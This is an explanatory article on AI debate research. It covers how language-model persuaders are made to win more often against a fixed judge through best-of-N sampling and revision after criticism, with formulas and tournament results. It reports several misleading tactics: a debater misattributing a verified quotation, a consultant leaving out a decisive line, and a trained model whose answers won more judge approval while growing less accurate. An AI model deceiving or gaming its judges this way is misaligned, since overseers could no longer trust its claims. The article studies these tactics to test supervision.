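# Best-of-N sampling and retries after criticism: strengthening an AI persuader against a fixed judge

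## The contest: a persuader, a fixed judge and a win rate

In research on AI and argument, a persuader is a language model assigned to convince a judge, either a person or another model, of a given answer or position, whether or not it is true. The persuader can win more often without further training by writing several drafts and sending only the one that a scoring model rates highest (best-of-N sampling), or by revising a draft after reading criticism of it. The judge is fixed, meaning that it does not learn or otherwise change while the persuader improves.

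Researchers strengthen persuaders for two reasons. The first is to test supervision. People or older models may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and a weak persuader is a poor test of whether their verdicts stay reliable when a system tries hard to win them. The second is to measure how persuasive AI can become. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, more capable models could find persuasive arguments for arbitrary positions if the truth has little or no advantage.

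### One question about Teena

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed published experiment. In one transcript, the question is who Teena is in a science-fiction story and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both possible answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a character named Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, the two go prospecting, find no radioactivity and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. The judge, here a person, has not read the story and cannot look at it. Two language models with access to the full text argue, one for each answer.

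In the opening round, the model defending A quotes Eddie's remark that there must be some uranium around and a later line in which he calls off the search. The model defending B quotes Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. Both sides' quotations are genuine. A's defender then objects that the explanation comes after the hike, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B's defender quotes another genuine passage in which Eddie talks about uranium, and in the last round falls back on the looser claim that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The judge correctly picks A, with 85% confidence, because the isotope talk seems to have happened at dinner.

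In this format, called debate, two persuaders argue for opposite answers before one judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, reasoning that each side has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The standard comparison is consultancy, in which a single persuader argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask it questions. If B's defender had argued about Teena without an opponent, the judge would have seen a genuine quotation about isotopes and might never have heard of the dinner.

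In another transcript from the same experiment, a consultant had to explain why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The consultant was assigned to argue that Gorka uses a false name, but the true answer is that he is a visitor from another star. The judge asked directly whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied with more quotations from townspeople who had never heard of him, and left out a line about centuries of travel from a home near Canopus. The judge leaned towards the false-name answer.

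Best-of-N sampling adds one more participant, the scorer, which ranks the candidate replies before one is sent. The scorer may be the same model as the judge or a different one, and the choice matters.

Selecting or revising replies in this way happens at the time of use and doesn't change the persuader's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training does change them, so whatever won approval carries over into all its later replies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a weaker frozen judge voted eight times on each, and the average vote served as the reward for updating the model. A persuader that picks the best of sixteen drafts has to write sixteen more drafts to get the same benefit next time. Both approaches push towards the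 judge's approval, so researchers sometimes use selection as a stand-in for training; Kenton and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues that used best-of-N in place of debate training.

### The stories, the rules and the models

Khan and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. They used only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, so the human judges were unlikely to know them. They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited reading time answered it correctly and called it answerable and unambiguous, and fewer than half of the annotators given 45 seconds answered it correctly.

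They kept two of the four options: the correct answer and the best distractor, which is the wrong option that annotators considered most tempting. A tempting wrong answer matters because models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend a hopeless one, and a contest in which one side gives up measures very little.

A debate runs for three rounds, in which each persuader writes an opening statement, then an attack on the opponent's case, then a rebuttal. In each round both persuaders write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. They may think in a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge sees. The prompt sets a target of about 100 words per argument, and the accepted range is 70 to 150. Consultants get up to 300 words per argument, so a full transcript in either format has at most 900 words.

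A simple program looks for an exact match for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks the quotation as verified or unverified. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. The check establishes that the words occur in the story, but not who speaks them or when.

The tournament, held in December 2023, had twenty persuaders built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some submitted their only draft (bo1), some submitted the best of up to 32 drafts (bo32), and others revised a draft using the most helpful of several criticisms (c16 means sixteen criticisms). GPT-4-Turbo judged their arguments on 291 questions, and the researchers later had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. In a separate trial, 21 paid human judges decided contests on 47 questions.

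In this set-up, the judge is weaker than the persuaders only because it cannot see the story; it may be the same model. This limits how far the results generalise. Newer experiments create the gap differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see both the task (code or logic puzzles) and the proposed answer, but used a less capable model as judge, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about science and technology, with lay people and a range of other models as judges and again no hidden text.

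This difference affects which skills the persuader needs to win. When the judge can't see the story, much of the skill is in choosing quotations. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. A persuader can get better at finding the right passage without getting better at explaining a proof.

### Win rate and Elo rating

Take a set of questions, each with two answers, and let persuader P1 defend one answer to each question and P2 the other. The share of questions on which the judge picks P1's answer is a raw win rate, and it is not a fair one, because some answers are easier to defend than others. So the two persuaders argue every question again with the sides exchanged, and the win rate is the average:

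```
win rate of P1 = ½ × (share won on the original sides
                      + share won on the exchanged sides)
```

Suppose P1 wins 80% of its contests when it has the correct answer and 40% when it has the wrong one. If it defends each equally often, its win rate is 60%. A win rate above 50% means P1 is more persuasive to this judge than its opponent is.

Model judges also tend to favour whichever answer appears in a certain position, so Khan and colleagues had them read each transcript twice, with the order of the debaters swapped the second time. This precaution is separate from having the debaters exchange sides.

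Win rates compare two persuaders at a time. To place twenty on one scale without playing all 190 possible pairings, the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each persuader gets a number E, and the difference between two numbers predicts the win rate:

```
predicted win rate of P1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))
```

Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%, or ten wins to one loss. The formula also runs backwards. If P1's win rate is w, then

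```
E1 − E2 = 400 × log10( w / (1 − w) )
```

In one match of the tournament, GPT-3.5-Turbo played against itself, with one side sending the best of 16 drafts and the other sending its only draft. The best-of-16 side won 77.4% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Its odds of winning were therefore 0.774/0.226, or about 3.42. The base-10 logarithm of 3.42 is about 0.535, and multiplying that by 400 gives an Elo difference of about 214 points.

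That figure comes from a single match. The published ratings are fitted to all the matches together, using an optimiser that looks for the twenty ratings whose predicted win rates have the smallest squared error against the observed ones. The fitted gap between two persuaders can therefore differ somewhat from the gap implied by their own match. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the zero point is a convention (here, Claude 2.1 with a single draft). The scale also assumes that a single number can describe each persuader's strength, which would fail if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. A rating applies only to the judge, or pool of judges, whose verdicts were used to fit it.

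### Winning, persuading and being right

"A stronger persuader" can mean one that wins more often before this judge, one that is more persuasive to judges in general, or one that brings the judge to the right answer more often. The win rate measures only the first, but people routinely treat it as a measure of the other two as well.

Testing whether the advantage extends to judges in general requires a held-out judge, whose preferences played no part in choosing or revising the replies. The match between the two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo provides preliminary evidence. The best-of-16 version won 77.4% when GPT-4-Turbo was both scorer and judge. On the same transcripts, it won 72.8% with Claude 2.1 as judge and 64.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. Its advantage fell from about 214 rating points to 171 and 102 respectively, so most of it remained with Claude 2.1 and about half with GPT-3.5-Turbo.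 Replies that suit GPT-4-Turbo's preferences may not explain the whole drop, because weaker judges in this experiment generally distinguished good persuaders from bad ones less sharply.

Some of what sways a judge is peculiar to that judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a fixed piece of innocuous padding produced a measured bias towards the padded text of 0.547 in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 in models from MiniMax. A persuader that learned to pad would therefore gain much more with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge than with the MiniMax models. Human readers may differ from a model judge even more, and researchers have begun to compare the two. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) compares human experts' ratings of argument strength with model judges' verdicts in legal cases argued by two competing advocates.

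A separate measure, judge accuracy, is the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same persuader. One copy wins whenever the other loses, so the win rate averaged over both sides is 50%, whatever the accuracy.

Consultancy shows most clearly how the two measures can part. Let the consultant win a share c of its contests when its answer is correct and a share w when it is wrong, with equal numbers of each:

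```
win rate       = (c + w) / 2
judge accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2
```

A consultant with a 100% win rate leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, no better than chance. If practice raises w, the consultant's win rate when arguing for the wrong answer, by ten points and leaves c, its win rate when arguing for the right one, unchanged, the overall win rate rises five points and accuracy falls five. If practice raises c by ten points instead, both rise five, so the overall win rate alone doesn't show whether the judge has become more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that when they trained a model without a critic to argue against it, the judge increasingly approved of its answers while those answers became less accurate. Whether a stronger persuader helps or misleads the judge depends partly on the format.

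A single argument can persuade its judge and still be a poor one. Another of the 2023 transcripts concerns a story in which a man named Paul is in Tangier, and the question is what he is doing there. Paul tells the narrator that he is researching for a meat trust, and the narrator replies that he is scouting for thrill tourists. The correct answer is that Paul wants a source of protein. The persuader defending the wrong answer quoted the narrator's line about thrill tourists and attributed it to Paul in three consecutive rounds. The program marked the quotation as verified because the words appear in the story. The opponent correctly objected, but kept repeating the line about the meat trust and never quoted the sentence right after the narrator's speech, in which Paul frowns at what he has just heard.

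The human judge could not tell who was speaking, relied on the highlighted quotation and chose the wrong answer. This counts as a success in the win rate, although the argument misled the judge. The argument also seems unlikely to do well with judges in general, because it works only on someone who takes the verified mark as proof of who spoke. Even this judge reported only 55% confidence, the lowest figure the form accepted for a chosen answer.

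## Best-of-N sampling and the gain to expect from it

Best-of-N sampling works because a language model writes something different each time it answers the same prompt. The model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and at higher values it picks less probable words more often. Out of sixteen drafts of an argument, some will be better than others, and the scorer is used to pick the best one.

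### How sixteen drafts become one argument

Khan and colleagues ran this loop in every round, separately for each debater:

```
draw N drafts, given the story, the question, the assigned answer
    and the transcript so far
for each draft:
    remove the private scratchpad
    mark each quotation as verified or unverified
    add the draft to the transcript, with a stock reply for the opponent
    score = log probability that the scorer picks the assigned answer
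send the draft with the highest score
```

The scorer was GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, had no access to the story. The two debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument doesn't exist yet when the scorer chooses. The stock reply used in its place is always "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."

The scorer's prompt asks for a single letter, A or B. Before answering, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the researchers collected the logarithms of the five highest. If the debater was defending A, the draft's score was the logarithm of the probability of A. A score of 0 would mean certainty, and more negative scores mean less confidence. If the debater's letter was not among the top five, the draft got a score of −100, which in practice ruled it out. The probability is more useful than the verdict because the scorer might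 pick A for all sixteen drafts, and the verdicts would then not show which draft was best.

The researchers published two scored drafts from a debate about what the narrator, Corrigan, thinks of Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. The debater argues that Corrigan distrusts him. One draft quotes Corrigan refusing to be cheated and then curtly saying goodbye to Gorb. It scored −0.00015, which corresponds to a probability of 99.98%. The other quotes Corrigan admitting that he can appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which an opponent could use against the debater. It scored −0.048, or about 95.4%. The loop selects the first draft, although the scorer gave the answer a very high probability both times, perhaps because the stock reply contains no reason to doubt it.

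Model judges favour longer arguments, so a scorer choosing freely among drafts would partly select for length. To prevent this, the researchers generated three completions for every draft they needed and discarded those outside the permitted length. If too few remained, they filled the gap with rejected completions, cutting any that were too long. Best-of-16 therefore took 48 completions per debater per round. The researchers applied the same filter for single-draft debaters, so each of their drafts also came from a batch of three, but no scorer compared the three for persuasiveness.

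### Voting and trying again

Best-of-N changes only the arguments the judge reads. It is easy to confuse with majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. Voting can't choose among a persuader's hundred-word arguments, because they all defend the same answer and no two will be identical. Khan and colleagues did use voting, but on the verdicts, which changes the judge itself. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times at a temperature of 0.8 and the majority verdict counted, its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors. Using more than three votes brought no further gain.

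A persuader that may try again in front of the judge has a much easier task. Suppose that a share p of its drafts on some question would win, and that it can submit N of them one after another until one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

With p = 20% and sixteen attempts, the formula gives 97%. In best-of-N, the judge sees one draft and decides once, so the persuader can reach 97% only if the scorer picks a winning draft whenever the sixteen include one. The formula is therefore an upper limit for best-of-N on that question, and a published success rate "within sixteen tries" is not comparable with a best-of-16 win rate.

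The formula also shows that extra drafts help most on questions where p is between 0 and 1. If p is 0, no draft will win, and if p is 1, the first draft is enough.

### The gain with a perfectly consistent judge

To see how large the gain could be, suppose that the judge ranks all possible replies from best to worst without ties, always picks the side with the higher-ranked reply, and shares its ranking with the scorer. Suppose also that both persuaders draw their drafts from the same pool. One of them draws N drafts and sends the best, and the other sends its only draft. There are N + 1 drafts in all, and each is equally likely to be the best of them. The second persuader wins only if the best one happens to be its own, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). The same reasoning covers a match between a persuader with M drafts and one with N:

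```
best-of-N against a single draft:   N / (N + 1)
best-of-M against best-of-N:        M / (M + N)
```

The best of four drafts would beat a single draft 80% of the time, the best of sixteen 94.1% of the time, and the best of thirty-two 97.0% of the time. In the second formula the odds of winning are M to N, so the Elo difference is 400 × log10(M/N). Doubling the number of drafts therefore adds about 120 points, whether from one to two or from sixteen to thirty-two, and sixteen drafts would add 482 points over one.

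The N/(N + 1) result also follows from the formula for repeated attempts. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N is N/(N + 1). So the ideal gain assumes that questions are spread evenly, from those on which almost no draft wins to those on which almost every draft does. In a real debate, the two sides defend different answers, one of them wrong, and p may be close to 0 or 1 for many questions.

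*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives N/(N + 1) as the exact win rate of best-of-N over the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is an upper bound, and that the true rate is lower when the same reply can turn up twice. Its simplest example is a model with only two possible replies, one good and one bad, that are equally likely. With enough drafts, best-of-N almost always sends the good reply. But the original model's single draft is also the good reply half the time, and each of those ties counts as half a win, so the win rate never exceeds 75%.

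Hundred-word arguments very rarely repeat word for word. If no single argument has more than a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, the bound that Beirami and colleagues prove puts the loss for sixteen drafts below one thousandth of a percentage point. But drafts with different wording can still have the same effect on the judge. If most of the drafts rest on the same quotation and the judge's decision depends mainly on that quotation, the persuader has far fewer than sixteen effectively different replies to choose from.

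The 94.1% bound applies to a single reply, but a debate has three rounds with a new selection in each. If the qualities of the three arguments added up, and each followed a normal distribution, an ideal best-of-16 debater would beat a single-draft debater more than 99% of the time. This makes 94.1% a fairly low benchmark for a whole debate.

### How far selection changes the persuader

Selection makes some arguments more common, but it can't produce one that the model would never have written. In the distribution that Beirami and colleagues derive, no reply becomes more than N times as likely as before. An argument that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts appears at most 16 times in 10,000 under best-of-16.

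The usual measure of the total change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the replies that the persuader actually sends, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the selection has made each reply. Beirami and colleagues prove that log N − (N − 1)/N (with natural logarithms), which earlier papers had treated as the exact value for best-of-N, is only an upper bound. The bound is 1.84 for N = 16 and 2.50 for N = 32. In the example with two possible replies, the true value never exceeds 0.69, while the bound keeps growing with N.

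A small distance matters because a model that stays close to the original probably keeps its other abilities. *BoNBoN Alignment* finds that best-of-N's win rate is within one percentage point of the best possible at each distance. This supports using best-of-N as a stand-in for training, at least for mild training. Training can also take a model much further from the original, but by the formula, best-of-N would need about 60,000 drafts per reply to reach a KL divergence of 10.

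The persuader can also keep drawing drafts until one scores above a preset threshold, instead of drawing a fixed number. If one draft in sixteen clears the threshold, this takes sixteen drafts on average, the same as best-of-16. The chosen reply then outscores a fresh draft 96.9% of the time, compared with at most 94.1% for best-of-16, but its KL divergence from the original model is 2.77 instead of at most 1.84. Beirami and colleagues conclude that redrawing raises the score more for a given amount of computing, while best-of-N gives a better win rate for a given KL divergence.

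### The gain in the tournament

Khan and colleagues' tournament of December 2023 included ten matches between two versions of the same model that, apart from temperature, differed only in how many drafts they chose from. The table compares the win rate of the version with more drafts to the ideal, M/(M + N). GPT-4-Turbo was both scorer and judge for these results.

| Persuader | Drafts | Ideal win rate | Observed win rate |
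|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 80.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 against 4 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 94.1% | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 80.0% | 59.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 8 | 66.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 80.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 66.7% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 80.0% | 50.9% |
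| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 66.7% | 49.5% |

The table omits three further matches involving a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater because the debater is labelled best-of-2 in the list of results but described as using two criticisms in the list of players.

More drafts helped in nine of the ten matches, but every result was far below the ideal. Each match covered 291 questions, each debated twice with the sides swapped, for a total of 582 debates. If those debates were independent, the standard error would be about two percentage points. The gap between 50.4% and 66.7% is therefore much too large to be chance, but 50.4% can't be distinguished from 50%.

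GPT-3.5-Turbo gained the most. With sixteen drafts, it rated 214 Elo points higher than with one, a little under half of the ideal 482. Claude 2.1 gained about 70 points from its first four drafts and another 39 from going to sixteen. GPT-4-Turbo with several drafts never faced GPT-4-Turbo with one, but both versions met the same Claude 2.1 debater, which combined four drafts with criticism. Best-of-4 GPT-4-Turbo beat it in 53.4% of contests and single-draft GPT-4-Turbo in 44.6%, which suggests a gain of about 61 points, compared with an ideal of 241. Going from four drafts to sixteen added about 24 more.

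After that, the gain nearly stops. Khan and colleagues report a plateau beyond sixteen drafts for GPT-4-Turbo. They suggest temperature as a possible cause, because they raised it from 0.8 to 1.0 for best-of-32, which may have made the drafts too varied. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because best-of-8 and best-of-16 both ran at 0.8 and the match between them was already close to even.

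The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts. GPT-3.5-Turbo with sixteen drafts won 42.3% of its contests against Claude 2.1 with a single draft. The gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo was smaller, and with GPT-4-Turbo judging, best-of-4 Claude 2.1 finished above single-draft GPT-4-Turbo in the final ranking. Newer debates also show sizeable differences between models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 an Elo rating of +110.7 when both sides write simultaneously, while the other models it compares have win rates around or below 50%.

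In a separate four-player tournament with Claude 2.1, Khan and colleagues compared two easy ways of strengthening a given model: best-of-N sampling and adding transcripts of earlier debates, with the winner marked, to the debater's prompt. Eight transcripts raised the debater's rating slightly, but thirty-two left it weaker than with none. Best-of-8 did much better than either.

### Why the gain falls short

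Some questions may go the same way however well anyone argues. Perhaps one passage in the story settles the matter and both sides always find it. A simple model shows how much this could explain. It is only an illustration, and Khan and colleagues did not fit it. Let a share d of the questions be fixed in this way. The two persuaders exchange sides, so each wins half of the contests on those questions. On all the others, let best-of-M achieve its ideal gain:

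```
win rate of best-of-M over best-of-N = d × ½ + (1 − d) × M / (M + N)
```

d has to be 38% for best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo to beat the single-draft version 77.4% of the time. It has to be 66% to explain the same model's result with eight drafts against four, and 98% to explain GPT-4-Turbo's result with sixteen against eight. All these matches used the same questions and the same judge, so d should have come out about the same each time if fixed questions were the only cause.

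The tournament also puts an upper limit on d. A persuader that wins every contest that argument can affect has a win rate of 1 − d/2. In the most lopsided match, Claude 2.1, revising its drafts after criticism, beat single-draft GPT-3.5-Turbo in 86.5% of contests, so the quality of the arguments can have been irrelevant on at most 27% of the questions. With d at 27%, sixteen GPT-4-Turbo drafts should still have beaten eight about 62% of the time, not 50.4%. More questions may be fixed when both debaters are competent, since a weak debater like GPT-3.5-Turbo may lose some of them by blundering. Even so, fixed questions are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

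A likelier explanation for much of the rest is that the drafts resemble each other. In the ideal calculation, the slightest difference in quality decides a contest, but a real judge may miss a small difference or give more weight to something else. The gain then depends on how much better the best draft is than the average one. If the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of 4 is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.77, and the best of 32 is 2.07. The last sixteen drafts therefore add only 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for the first three extra drafts.

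A second model assumes that each standard deviation of quality is worth a fixed number of Elo points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 214 points over 1.77 standard deviations is 121 points each, so four drafts should beat one 67% of the time, and eight should beat four 57% of the time. The observed figures are 62.1% and 55.6%. The fit is rough, but better than that of the first model with d at 38%, which gives 69% and 60%. For GPT-4-Turbo, the match between sixteen and four drafts suggests only about 32 points per standard deviation. Sixteen drafts should then beat eight, and thirty-two should beat sixteen, only slightly more than 51% of the time. A match of 582 debates can't reliably detect so small an advantage, which may be the whole explanation for the plateau.

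There is some direct evidence that GPT-4-Turbo's drafts give best-of-N less to choose from. Its arguments stayed closer to the 100-word target than those of the other models, and most of its quotations were genuine. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 invented quotations more often, which made their arguments easier for the scorer to reject. For all three models, debaters that used best-of-N or criticism had more verified quotations on average. Khan and colleagues also found that the gap between the scorer's ratings of the best and worst of sixteen drafts was larger when the debater was defending the wrong answer. They infer that best-of-N works in good part by discarding poor arguments.

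Discarding poor arguments doesn't help if none of the drafts contains a good one. The human judges in the same study read debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters that each chose from sixteen drafts. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it left out a line from the story that would have settled the question. If that line was missing from all sixteen drafts, even a perfect scorer could not have selected a draft that used it.

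The scorer also has less information than the judge. It sees the opponent's arguments from earlier rounds but not the reply that will appear beside the draft it is choosing. In the debate about Teena, the quotation about isotopes looks stronger than it is because the stock reply doesn't point out that the conversation was at dinner. The scorer also has to name a letter immediately, while the judge writes out its reasoning first, so the two can disagree even when they are the same model. Because the scorer chooses one round at a time, it can't save a good quotation for the rebuttal.

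The debaters also ran at different temperatures, 0.4 with a single draft and 0.8 with 4 to 16 drafts, whereas the ideal calculation requires the single draft to be a random pick from the same pool. If GPT-3.5-Turbo argues better at 0.4, the best-of-16 version chose from worse drafts on average, so the 214 points understate the gain from selection. If it argues worse at 0.4, part of the 214 points comes from the temperature. The published matches don't separate the two effects.

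### How far better arguments move a verdict

Khan and colleagues chose questions that have a correct answer. Arguments might carry more weight on questions without one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measures this with much newer models. Its legal cases are fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges disagreed. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, decided cases on randomly drawn pairs of arguments. The study did not use best-of-N selection. Its arguments differed in quality because four different models wrote them, and those differences are probably larger than the differences between several drafts by one model.

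Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Each advocate argued for either side at random, so these rates don't depend on which party had the better case. The averages correspond to roughly 56 to 147 Elo points. Even on questions that divided professional judges, the stronger advocate's advantage was usually smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain from sixteen drafts.

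The study also found that judges significantly favoured one party, across the whole set of arguments, in 40% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge and the material the advocates had. This is the closest available measurement to the share d, but it differs because a judge that leans towards one party can still change its verdict. In its setting with more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 87% of cases when the advocates had only the facts. If no argument could have changed those verdicts, no advocate could have won more than about 57% of the time, but the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 73% of trials before this judge.

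A stronger advocate can have a similarly small advantage with two judges for opposite reasons. With GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning as the judge, the stronger advocate won about 61% of the time on average, compared with about 59% with the small model GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning. When each judge saw only an argument against the verdict it had reached unaided, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in 17% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 82%. Swapping the order of the two parties reversed 17% of GPT-5.1's verdicts and 58% of GPT-5-nano's. GPT-5.1 seems to hold to its own reading of a case, while GPT-5-nano seems largely unable to tell which of two arguments is better. Extra drafts would probably gain little with either judge, and the win rate alone would not show which kind of judge the persuader was facing.

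Better material also helped only slightly. In eight head-to-head tests, one copy of an advocate had a summary of the arguments the lawyers actually made in the case, and the other had only the facts. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. The benefit was larger for GPT-4o, the weakest of the four advocates, than for GPT-5.1, the strongest.

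## Retrying after criticism

Best-of-N sampling can only select among arguments the persuader has already written. A critic can add new material by rereading the story, finding a line that every draft missed and telling the persuader to quote it.

### Three ways to try again

Retries differ in what the persuader knows when it makes its next attempt.

In private revision, the persuader improves a draft before the judge sees anything. The best-known version is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model writes a reply, comments on it and rewrites it, and can repeat the cycle several times. Khan and colleagues' tournament used a version called critique-and-refinement, which produces several criticisms and revises the draft once, using the most helpful one. In both methods, the feedback is only a model's guess at what would improve the reply.

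A persuader can also try again after losing. In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023 for tasks such as programming, a model attempts a task, receives feedback that it failed, writes a note about what went wrong, and reads the note before its next attempt. A persuader using this method bases its note on the judge's actual verdict and any reasons the judge gives. The judge evaluates each attempt with no record of earlier ones.

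Finally, the persuader can keep arguing in the same conversation. It again learns from the judge's replies, but now the judge also sees the earlier exchange. The judge's weights are still fixed, but reading its own earlier answers before each new argument can make it harder or easier to persuade.

New attempts and follow-ups use information about the judge that private revision lacks. For example, if the judge's criticism is that a quotation was taken out of context, the persuader can fix that. Using the judge's own model as the scorer narrows this gap because the score previews the verdict, but the score doesn't include the judge's reasons.

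### One revision, step by step

Khan and colleagues combined criticism and best-of-N in a single procedure, which a debater runs in every round:

```
write A drafts and keep the one the scorer rates highest
if using criticism:
    write C criticisms of that draft
    keep the criticism rated most helpful
    write A revisions in the light of that criticism
    keep the revision the scorer rates highest
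send the argument kept last
```

A debater labelled c16 writes one draft, gets sixteen criticisms and writes one revision. A debater labelled bo4 c8 writes four drafts, gets eight criticisms of the best one and writes four revisions. With one draft and one criticism, the procedure amounts to one pass of Self-Refine.

The critic can read the story and sees the draft after the program has marked each quotation as verified or unverified. It looks for repeated or unverified quotations, passages that help the opponent, and useful quotations that the draft overlooked. GPT-4-Turbo then rates each criticism by the log probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the criticism is helpful. Like the judge, this rater has no access to the story, so it can't check that a recommended passage exists. Khan and colleagues mention the critic's misquotations as something still to improve.

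The debater receives the chosen criticism as a follow-up message and rewrites its argument. Each criticism has at most two bullet points and a limit of 150 words. When the researchers allowed five points, debaters tried to act on all of them and ignored their own word limit. (Revision tends to make arguments longer in any case, which is one reason for the strict limit on arguments.)

Unlike best-of-N, retrying after criticism discards the original draft even if it was better than the revision. A c16 debater sends the only revision it writes. A bo4 c8 debater chooses among four revisions, but it can't choose the original draft.

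### Results in the tournament

The table shows how often a debater using criticism beat a version of the same model that used no criticism and either one draft or up to eight. GPT-4-Turbo rated all the drafts and criticisms, so the judges in the last two columns played no part in choosing the arguments.

| Debater using criticism | Opponent | GPT-4-Turbo judging | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5-Turbo judging |
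|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo c16 | bo1 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo c16 | bo4 | 43.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo c16 | bo8 | 41.4% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo bo4 c8 | bo8 | 42.7% | 46.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude 2.1 c2 | bo1 | 54.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude 2.1 c2 | bo4 | 41.3% | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| Claude 2.1 c16 | bo4 | 43.0% | 45.3% | 52.1% |
| Claude 2.1 c16 | bo8 | 39.8% | 40.4% | 47.0% |
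| Claude 2.1 bo4 c8 | bo8 | 49.1% | 53.0% | 56.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, sixteen criticisms barely helped GPT-4-Turbo as persuader. Its win rate was 50.4%, and the difference from 50% is well within the standard error of about two percentage points. Eight drafts without criticism clearly beat one draft with sixteen criticisms. They also beat four drafts combined with eight criticisms, although the combination used twice as many model calls.

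Claude 2.1 gained more, with two criticisms lifting it about 31 Elo points above its single-draft version. Its c16 version never met the single-draft version, but both played single-draft GPT-4-Turbo, winning 45.0% and 41.8% of those contests respectively, which suggests a gain of about 23 points. Best-of-4 raised Claude 2.1 by about 70 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have gained still more from two criticisms. One of its debaters beat the single-draft version in 58.3% of contests, a lead of about 58 points, but the published lists label that debater differently, so it is unclear whether it used two criticisms.

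Criticism did better with the other two judges than with GPT-4-Turbo in every row of the table. Weaker judges move all results towards 50%, which could explain the gains in rows where criticism lost, but not the rise from 54.4% to 56.4% for Claude 2.1 c2, or from 49.1% to 53.0% and 56.0% for Claude 2.1 bo4 c8. Best-of-N selects arguments directly for GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, while criticism targets that verdict less directly. Some of best-of-N's lead therefore seems specific to that judge.

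### Are useful criticisms hard to write?

Khan and colleagues suggest that generating useful criticism is harder than identifying a good argument. The tournament results are only partly consistent with this.

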